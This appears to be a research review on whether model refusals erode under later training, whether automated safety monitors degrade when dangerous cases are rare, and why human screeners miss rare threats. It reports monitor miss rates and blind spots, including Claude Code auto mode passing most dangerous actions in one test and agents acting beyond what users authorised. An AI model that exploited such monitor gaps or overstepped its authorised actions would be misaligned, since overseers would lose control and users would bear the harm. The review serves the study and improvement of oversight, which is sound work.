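In this experiment, the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The method of training made no further difference. The researchers also calculated which written labels would teach the new task with the smallest possible change, and a network trained on those forgot even less than one trained by reward. So the harm comes from imitating answers that the model would hardly ever have given, rather than from imitation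 itself.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar but weaker relationship in a language model with 3 billion parameters. When they trained it on mathematics, science questions and tool use, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Their tests covered general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and code, but not refusals.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) did include two sets of safety tests in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured the average drop in score on other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B lost 28 to 39 points when trained on answers written by a larger model. With GRPO, it lost 3.4 points after training on instruction following and nothing after the other two tasks.

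They also tested which part of GRPO limited forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler reward method that doesn't compare answers within a group caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The important factor was that the model learned from its own current answers. Imitation also caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data and learned only from the correct ones. A single set written before training began was not enough.

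This is encouraging for refusals, but Chen, Razin and colleagues report only averages of five results, two of which come from safety tests. A loss of 5 points on both safety tests would not show in the average if the other three results rose by about 3.3 points each. Forgetting was also less closely linked to KL divergence than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. Some models had a higher KL divergence than others but forgot less.

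### Which prompts does the KL penalty cover?

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, reply that reinforcement learning does forget, and that the usual KL penalty can't be relied on to stop it. GRPO's penalty compares the current model $\pi_\theta$ with an earlier one $\pi_{\text{old}}$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}_{\text{new}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

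Forgetting happens on prompts from earlier tasks, so they argue that the quantity to limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}_{\text{old}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

The two expressions put the models in a different order, but the change of prompts matters more. The first expression can stay close to zero while the second grows, because a model can answer mathematics problems almost as it did before and still answer everything else differently. The first is a good substitute for the second only when the old and new prompts are alike.

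Luo and colleagues prove that the second expression does limit forgetting. If rewards on the old task range over $B$ and answers have at most $H$ fragments, the average reward on that task can change by no more than

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per fragment on old prompts. Suppose the old task is refusing harmful requests, a refusal scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. With answers of up to 100 fragments, an average divergence of 0.0002 per fragment guarantees that the refusal rate changes by at most 10 percentage points. No value of the first expression gives a comparable guarantee for requests that are missing from the new data.

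Their experiments support part of the argument. They trained models that handle both images and text on five visual reasoning tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, measured first on each task right after training on it and then on all five tasks at the end.

| Training method | Right after each task | At the end | Drop |
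|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a related reward method | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

All the reward methods caused substantial forgetting, which contradicts the idea that on-policy training avoids it, but they all caused less than training on written answers did. The KL penalty seems to have helped this model somewhat, though Luo and colleagues report no consistent gain in final accuracy across the model sizes they tested. Their own method, which protects selected weights, reduced the drop to 2.4 points.

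None of these tasks involves safety, so the experiments can't show how fast refusals would drift under the same training. To refuse, a model only has to get the opening of its answer right, which might make refusals either more durable or more fragile than performance on these tasks. The results of Cho and colleagues suggest that refusals drift slowly when the training is a single run on mathematics or code. Luo and colleagues trained on five different tasks in sequence, and nobody in this debate has repeated that experiment to test whether refusals last.

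The disagreement with Shenfeld and colleagues is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest. *RL's Razor* treats divergence on new prompts as a predictor of forgetting, and its reward training used no KL penalty. A small change on new prompts may often accompany a small change elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee one. For refusals, researchers could settle the matter by measuring divergence on harmful requests directly. They could compare the model with a copy of the starting model on a fixed set of these requests at intervals during training on harmless tasks, while keeping the requests out of the training data.

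### Is this the full loop?

These experiments show what happens to refusals when later training contains nothing to refuse, but they don't show refusals causing that absence, because people chose the harmless data and the models' refusals had no effect on it. Hahm and colleagues observe that people usually collect agent data from ordinary tasks where nothing dangerous comes up.

On-policy training is a little closer to the loop, because the model learns from answers it produces itself. But people still choose the prompts, and a set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests however cautious the model becomes.

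A model's refusals could indirectly weaken refusal in later models if a company trained each new model on conversations with the previous one. Users might stop sending requests they expect the model to refuse. The company might also keep only conversations that ended in a completed task or a good rating, which would drop most of the refusals. Chen, Razin and colleagues used a similar filter when they kept only correct answers for a model to imitate. The filter would have removed any refusals as wrong answers, but their prompts were harmless, so those refusals would have been mistakes.

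None of these studies shows that developers drop refused conversations from later training sets, or that a model's refusals have weakened for this reason. Researchers could test for the effect by training two successors on one model's conversation logs, the first on a sample of all the conversations and the second on an equal number that passed the usual quality filter. They would have to count the refusals in each set. If the second successor refused fewer harmful requests, and its own filtered logs then contained even fewer refusals, the model's behaviour would be shaping its training data in the way the loop requires. Researchers should also test the first successor, because refusals may weaken even without filtering if almost all the conversations are harmless.

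## What happens to an automated monitor that rarely has anything to catch?

A monitor can run short of danger cases because the system it watches has become safer. If engineers then retrain the monitor on recent traffic, it may get worse at detecting danger, but if they leave it unchanged, it may go out of date as the inputs change. Either way, they may not be able to tell, because they need real danger cases to test the monitor and few arrive. Researchers have seen a monitor fail after it was left unchanged and have explained why monitors are hard to test, but nobody appears to have shown a monitor getting worse because it had too little to catch.

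### The price of an example

Saunders and colleagues worked out how much human time it takes to train a monitor when danger is rare. Their blocker, the classifier that took over from the human overseer in Pong, needed examples of catastrophic moves, and the overseer had to watch everything the agent did to collect them. The total time is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

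where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 15,900 seconds, or roughly four and a half hours.

The figure is low because the agent was still playing badly. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to keep the paddle out of the forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples to train the classifier would then take 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 days for an overseer working eight hours a day.

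Faster labelling would not solve the problem. Saunders and colleagues assume a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, which still means two weeks of continuous watching. They also suggest letting the overseer rest while the agent is far from danger. But the program that calls the overseer back must never miss a new kind of danger, so it needs much the same ability the monitor has yet to learn.

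Collecting examples to train the monitor takes much less work early in the agent's training, or with an agent that seeks out catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues point out that a monitor can take more work to train when its agent learns quickly, because the agent stops making mistakes sooner.

### When a fixed monitor goes out of date

In Pong, the blocker learned enough from the early examples to stop every catastrophe attempted by the original agent and by agents with other designs, including one previously rewarded for entering the strip. The Pong agent relapsed while it kept learning, but the blocker's weights were frozen, and the strip looked the same whichever agent approached it.

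The Road Runner blocker was also frozen, so forgetting can't explain its failure after 16 million frames. The agent had moved to a part of the screen that looked unlike the blocker's training examples. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. With a retrained blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

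This improvement came from correcting old labels, without adding examples of the new behaviour. Part of the fault was therefore probably in the blocker from the start, hidden by the low death rate early in training until the agent's change of behaviour exposed it.

Software can warn engineers when a monitor's inputs change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one such detector on four classifiers that screen text for harmful content. It detected 91.5% of the changes and gave false alarms on 5.6% of the streams without a change.

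However, a change in the inputs doesn't always make a monitor less accurate. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe how a redesigned website or an event like COVID-19 can change what honest customers do. They also describe cases where the inputs look the same but more of them are fraudulent. Nobody can detect that change until the correct labels arrive. If danger cases made up one input in 100,000 and then disappeared, a detector of input changes would probably miss that too.

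### What retraining on quiet traffic would do

Most classifiers learn by adjusting a score $z$, which they convert into a probability $p$ that the input is dangerous. With the usual training loss, each example changes the score in proportion to

$$\Delta z \propto y - p$$

where the label $y$ is 1 for a dangerous input and 0 for a safe one. Every safe example therefore lowers the score, and shared weights can lower the scores of dangerous inputs too. A language model that refuses eight times out of eight gets no reward signal under GRPO, but a monitor that sees only safe inputs gets a steady signal to raise fewer alarms.

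Suppose engineers train a monitor on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples, then retrain it on traffic in which one input in 100,000 is dangerous. Even if it learns perfectly, its log-odds scores should fall by $\ln(100{,}000) \approx 11.5$, because danger is now much less likely. An input it used to rate 99% likely to be dangerous would drop to about 0.1%. If the alarm still goes off only above 50%, it will stay silent for that input.

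This monitor has not forgotten, since it still ranks dangerous inputs above safe ones, and a lower alarm threshold would restore its performance. To demonstrate forgetting, an experimenter would have to show that the ranking had become worse. Engineers can also give danger cases extra weight in training, as Saunders and colleagues did in Road Runner, but this does nothing if the new data contain no danger cases.

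Tax and colleagues, who worked at the travel company Booking.com, write that online businesses have the resources to retrain their fraud models every day. They also describe a situation similar to the loop, in which a company has one model that checks customers when they log in and another when they pay. If the login model improves, it stops some of the fraudsters who would have reached the payment model, so the payment model receives different examples. The missing fraud may also come back, because fraudsters occasionally retry old methods. Tax and colleagues do not report a model that lost its ability to detect fraud because its examples changed in this way.

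A worse problem can arise when a monitor helps choose its own labels. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, explain that investigators can contact only a few cardholders each day, so they choose those with the riskiest transactions. Suppose a team treats every other transaction as genuine when it retrains the model. Any fraud the model missed is then labelled "safe" in the training data, and the model learns to miss similar fraud. Carcillo and colleagues recommend weighing checks on the most suspicious transactions against checks on others that might teach the model something new.

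### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank never finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, or whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, because judges chose to release them for reasons that may not be in the data.

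*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict. A tool trained only on data from released defendants has no direct evidence about the people judges considered most dangerous.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, count as detained the ten that the model rates riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar cases, and it provides no information about people whom even the lenient judge detained. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans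 make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for the same problem, and Ben-Michael and colleagues have demonstrated them in criminal justice.

Businesses can address this more directly. According to Tax and colleagues, many always approve a certain share of transactions, whatever the model predicts. This *control group* gives them an unbiased sample, but it means deliberately letting some fraud through. In a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions from 2013, 492 were fraudulent, or about one in 580. If a company with that rate approved a random 1% of a million transactions, the sample would contain about 17 frauds, and the company could calculate how much they cost.

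The same method is useless and unacceptable for rare, grave harms. If one input in 100,000 is dangerous, that sample would contain an average of 0.1 dangerous inputs. Collecting 120 would require letting 12 million inputs through unchecked, which no developer could justify if the dangerous ones sought help with a biological weapon.

Tax and colleagues discuss ways to choose the control group more carefully, for example by approving transactions with a low expected cost or a very uncertain score. This reduces fraud losses, but approving a potential mass-casualty weapon always risks severe harm.

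*Virtual Control Group* (2022) instead uses statistics to estimate the amount of fraud among blocked transactions. The researchers tested their estimates on the 2013 card data by pretending to block 100 transactions at a time. They could check the results because the dataset recorded which transactions were fraudulent, a record that a bank would not have if it had really blocked the payments.

Monitors of language models have almost the reverse problem. A person can read a blocked request and often judge whether it was dangerous, without anyone acting on the answer. Requests that pass are harder to check, because someone who has obtained dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to report it. Missed card fraud, by contrast, tends to be labelled after days or weeks, because cardholders who notice a fraudulent payment complain to the bank.

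### What silence can mean

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of danger, $d$ the share of danger cases that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of safe inputs that it flags by mistake. Its alarm rate is then

$$a = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$$

Suppose one input in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor flags 50 in every 100,000. At most one of those 50 alarms is real. If the monitor lost all ability to detect danger but kept making the same false alarms, the total would fall from 50 to 49, and nobody would notice. A steady alarm rate therefore shows that the monitor is running, but it is very weak evidence that the monitor can still detect danger.

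The formula also shows why a monitor might raise no real alarms. The first term, $\pi d$, is close to zero if danger is extremely rare (small $\pi$) or if the monitor misses nearly all of it (small $d$). Engineers need to know either $\pi$ or $d$ independently to work out the other.

To measure $d$ directly, they need true danger cases that they found without relying on the monitor. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of all danger cases, it has a chance of $(1-m)^n$ of catching $n$ in a row. To be 95% sure that it misses less than 1%, the engineers need this chance to be below 5% at $m = 0.01$:

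$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

So they need about 300 true cases with no misses. The table shows how much labelling this takes if one input in 100,000 is dangerous and a person labels every input at the speed of the Pong overseer.

| Miss rate to rule out | True cases needed | Inputs to search | Continuous labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 2.9 million | 27 days |
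| 5% or more | 59 | 5.9 million | 55 days |
| 1% or more | 299 | 30 million | 277 days |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 300 million | 7.6 years |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and represent the dangers the monitor will face. Three hundred copies of one request would provide little more evidence than one case. A single miss would raise the number of cases needed.

A lack of alarms can be hard to interpret. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months and raised around 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers like an AI system scheming against its developers.

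If the monitor reviewed at least 10 million independent sessions without giving a top-level alert, we can be 95% confident that it would give one in fewer than about one session in 3.3 million. But if it catches only a tenth of severe cases, as many as one session in 330,000 could contain one. According to IT Brief UK, no *real* conversation reached the highest level, which leaves open whether a staged one did. The absence of alerts would be much more reassuring if OpenAI had staged many severe cases and the monitor had given them all top-level alerts.

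A monitor can also raise no alarms because it is off, even when there is something to catch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month gap at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, when its bioweapon classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### Monitors that AI developers use

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a language model's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage reads signals inside the model as it writes an answer, and sends anything suspicious to a second classifier that uses more compute. The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, without letting it block anything. The first stage sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the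 second, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

They contrast this with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic described a year earlier. However, in their comparison the earlier design had a rate of 0.073% and two intermediate designs had rates of 0.036% to 0.038%, so the new design is not the main reason for the lower figure. They do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were dangerous.

The alarm rate also depends heavily on who is using the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test but 26% of those in a harder one. If more professional chemists started using a model, alarms could rise sharply without any increase in danger.

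Anthropic has also published miss rates for a different monitor, the classifier that decides which actions to block in Claude Code's "auto mode". Claude Code is a coding agent that can run commands on a user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a fast filter and for the full system, in which a second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 generated) |
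|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full system | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real set is small because a case enters it only if Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone records and labels it. With so few cases, the true figure behind the 17% could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also has a selective-labels problem, since it contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and so omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

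The full system missed real cases three times as often as generated ones. The real cases were actions that went further than the user had authorised, while the generated ones were attempts to send private data elsewhere, so the difference in miss rates doesn't show that generated cases are easier to catch. In most of the missed real cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

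Another test produced a far higher miss rate. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 142 dangerous actions, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through. Some of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows certain actions, such as editing files inside the project, without checking them. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. A monitor's miss rate therefore depends on the test cases, and without many real cases nobody can say which set of tests is closest to normal use.

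Anthropic later made auto mode the default for most users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure, based on a study with 1,053 paid testers, along with staged attacks and an analysis of real sessions. This comparison helps decide whether to replace human approval, but a monitor can match an average user and still miss many dangerous actions.

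Developers can also check one monitor against another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss don't lower them.

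Even so, a second monitor can find what the first one missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. The earlier lack of alerts was therefore due at least in part to missed cases.

### Why nobody has seen the decay

The monitors Anthropic describes seem to lack one of the conditions for starvation, because their training doesn't depend on recent traffic for dangerous cases. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on generated examples, so developers can keep as many dangerous cases as they want. Auto mode uses a general language model with written instructions, and self-assessment gives Claude a short instruction after each answer. Neither description mentions regular retraining on recent traffic.

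Some researchers also design their systems to avoid unnecessary retraining. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) puts a small, adjustable layer around a safety classifier and repairs that layer when the traffic changes. It fine-tunes the classifier only if the layer can't be repaired with a fixed number of labels. This limits how often the weights can drift, but the method still needs labelled examples, and labelling ordinary traffic may turn up no dangerous cases.

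The published figures are not enough to detect a slow decline. Most give a monitor's performance at only one time, and a change between two versions could come from a new model, new instructions or a different test. To find out whether a monitor gets worse because it is rarely trained on dangerous cases, a developer would have to retrain one copy repeatedly on traffic with few or no such cases, retrain another on the same traffic with dangerous cases added, and test both on a fixed set of dangerous cases that neither had seen.

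## Do human watchers miss more when threats are rare?

People usually miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched pictures somewhat like X-ray images of luggage. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

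In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for guns and knives in simulated baggage images. People missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. Training doesn't seem to prevent this. The same group later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the experiments it pooled.

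Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff says players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared, so a watcher who catches common threats every day may still miss an unusual one.

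### A test in a breast-screening clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Half showed cancer, and the other half came from women who had no sign of it for at least two more years. The researchers added them slowly enough that the share of cancers in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to 1%.

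The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

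Other medical studies have found no increase in misses. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology experiment in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices. But when the 2003 researchers reanalysed their data, they found that readers' confidence ratings shifted with prevalence. This suggests that rarity changed how readily the readers called something a disease, but not how well they could see it.

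### Missing more without seeing less

*Signal detection theory* makes this distinction precise. It assumes that each bag gives the watcher some amount of evidence of danger, and that the watcher reports a threat when the evidence exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose the evidence from safe bags averages 0 and the evidence from dangerous bags averages 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 2.5 is the watcher's *sensitivity*, or ability to tell the two apart. The error rates are then

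$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(t - 2.5), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(t)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The table applies this to 10,000 bags, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Threats missed | Safe bags flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 7 | 1,571 |
| 2.0 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 31 | 225 |
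| 3.1 | 72.6% | 0.1% | 73 | 10 |

Sensitivity is the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 almost exactly reproduces the rise in misses that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found. It also prevents more than 1,300 false alarms but adds 24 missed threats. A watcher trying only to minimise total errors would choose a threshold of about 3.1 and miss most of the threats. That is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but not if a miss means letting a bomb through.

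Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 papers and found that thresholds rose by 1.80 standard deviations at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because less precise studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that journals published mainly striking results. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

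A change of threshold alone explains the breast-screening results less well. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. In the simple model, a threshold change that reduced false alarms by that much would raise misses from 12% to only about 17%, but they rose to 30%. These rates are uncertain because there were only 50 cases of each kind, but other differences in the clinic, such as interruptions or shorter searches, may have contributed.

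### Early stopping and habit

People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping doesn't explain the higher miss rate in displays that change during the search.

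Habit is another possible cause. After hundreds of images without a target, a person may press the "no target" key before they can stop themselves, despite seeing the target. Fleck and Mitroff tested this by asking 20 adults to find tools among pictures of everyday objects. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets missed.

| Images containing a tool | No correction key | With key, before corrections | With key, after corrections |
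|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could press a key to correct themselves, the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. People without the key also slowed down after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were errors of action rather than perception.

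But even after corrections, people missed 10% of rare targets and 4% of common ones. A group of ten is too small to rule out a real difference. Wolfe and colleagues had also found that misses stayed fairly high when they made people respond more slowly. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe responded with *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*.

An experiment with very common targets is further evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people raised more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, but they didn't answer "target" any faster. Their threshold had moved, but a habit should also have sped up such a frequent answer.

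Error rates alone can't separate habit from a higher threshold. In the group without the correction key, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06% as tools became rarer. Combined with the miss rates, these averages give a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three tool frequencies, as would be expected if only the threshold had changed. The correction key provided further evidence by showing that people had seen many of the targets they missed.

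Habit probably matters more in some jobs than in others. Airport screeners spend about 3 to 5 seconds on a bag, so they could easily answer too fast. A radiologist who studies a scan for 30 to 90 seconds is less likely to do so.

### When rarity makes people report more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment in which David Levari and colleagues showed people dots on a scale from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

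Feedback seems to influence which effect occurs. In a later study with the same kind of dots, people who were told after every answer whether they had been right became stricter as targets became rarer, while people without feedback tended to widen the category. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found that rare targets led to more misses among 106 people who received feedback, but had no reliable effect on misses among 98 who didn't. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that this teaches people to expect nothing.

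However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and misses still tripled. They had told people before each set of images how common the targets would be, so expecting few targets may matter more than feedback. Radiologists also know that cancer is rare, without anyone reminding them after each scan.

### Threat image projection

Many airports use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. This makes threats less rare for screeners and lets airports measure how well each screener detects them.

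A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the projection; otherwise, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, report that a message also appears when a screener fails to respond to a projected threat in time. Screeners therefore learn about misses that they would otherwise rarely discover.

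Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained one. Ruling out a 1% miss rate requires roughly 300 threats. With threats in 2.9% of bags, a screener sees that many in a little over 10,000 bags, or about 11 hours of inspection at 4 seconds a bag.

Screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 projected threats each, provided the images were difficult enough, so about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The scores also predicted who would do better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

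These results show that projected threats can measure a screener's ability, but not that they improve it. An airport could test for improvement by giving the same covert tests to screeners who work with projections and screeners who work without them. Threats are also still rare at a rate of 2.9%, which is close to the 2% rate at which people in the tool-search experiment missed 31% of targets.

Screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, so they may learn to spot flaws in the projection instead of weapons. The airport's records also contained only hits and misses, so a screener who became more willing to raise alarms would appear to have become better at seeing threats. Systems that insert images of whole bags, including harmless ones, can measure false alarms too, but they don't work where screeners can see the passengers and their luggage.

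### A burst of frequent targets

A short session with many targets can make people more alert to rare ones afterwards. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. The group later found that newly trained airport screeners kept a lower threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again after such a burst.

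Wolfe ran an online experiment to study how long the change lasts. In it, 803 people judged whether pictures of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, and either 50% or 20% showed melanoma. When a block included feedback, people were more willing to report melanoma in the next block if the rate had been 50%, and less willing if it had been 20%. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

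These changes were small to moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign of fading after more than a day. But 80 pictures are far fewer than a screener sees in a shift, and a prevalence of 20% is not low. In an earlier experiment where prevalence changed gradually, people's thresholds tracked the prevalence in the previous two or three dozen images, so a long run of harmless bags might undo the benefit.

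Bursts also take time. An airport screener could inspect 80 bags in about five minutes, but the radiologists in the breast-screening study needed about three hours for 100 cases, so a burst of 80 would take them more than two hours.

False alarms can be a larger drawback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when fake targets were inserted into a simulated breast-screening task, people found more of the real ones but nearly tripled their false alarms. The method gave no better sensitivity than having two people check each image. Extra targets mostly seem to lower people's threshold for reporting a target, which is worthwhile when a missed threat is far worse than an unnecessary check.

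### Fatigue, trust and supervising machines

Fatigue can also cause misses, but it should get worse over time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic studies of sustained attention used brief signals that a tired person could miss by looking away, whereas an X-ray image stays visible until the screener has finished with it.

In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) had two groups of screeners inspect images for an hour, one with regular breaks and one without. Both groups maintained their performance, though their willingness to report a threat changed over time. In a four-month study at an airport, detection declined during a session only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a similar decline of 2% after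 ten minutes of heavy work, and a faster decline after that.

Fatigue is unlikely to explain the breast-screening result, because the radiologists missed fewer cancers during a three-hour laboratory session. It is harder to rule out in the tool-search experiment, where the block with the rarest targets was five times as long as the others.

Trust in automation is a separate problem because it can cause misses even when threats are common. A screener may not look carefully at a bag that a machine has marked as safe. *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs* notes that people don't always do better with an automated aid than without one. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied airport screeners working with an aid that sometimes raised false alarms or pointed to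 the wrong place. These screeners still inspected the images themselves, whereas someone supervising an automated car may have nothing to do for hours.

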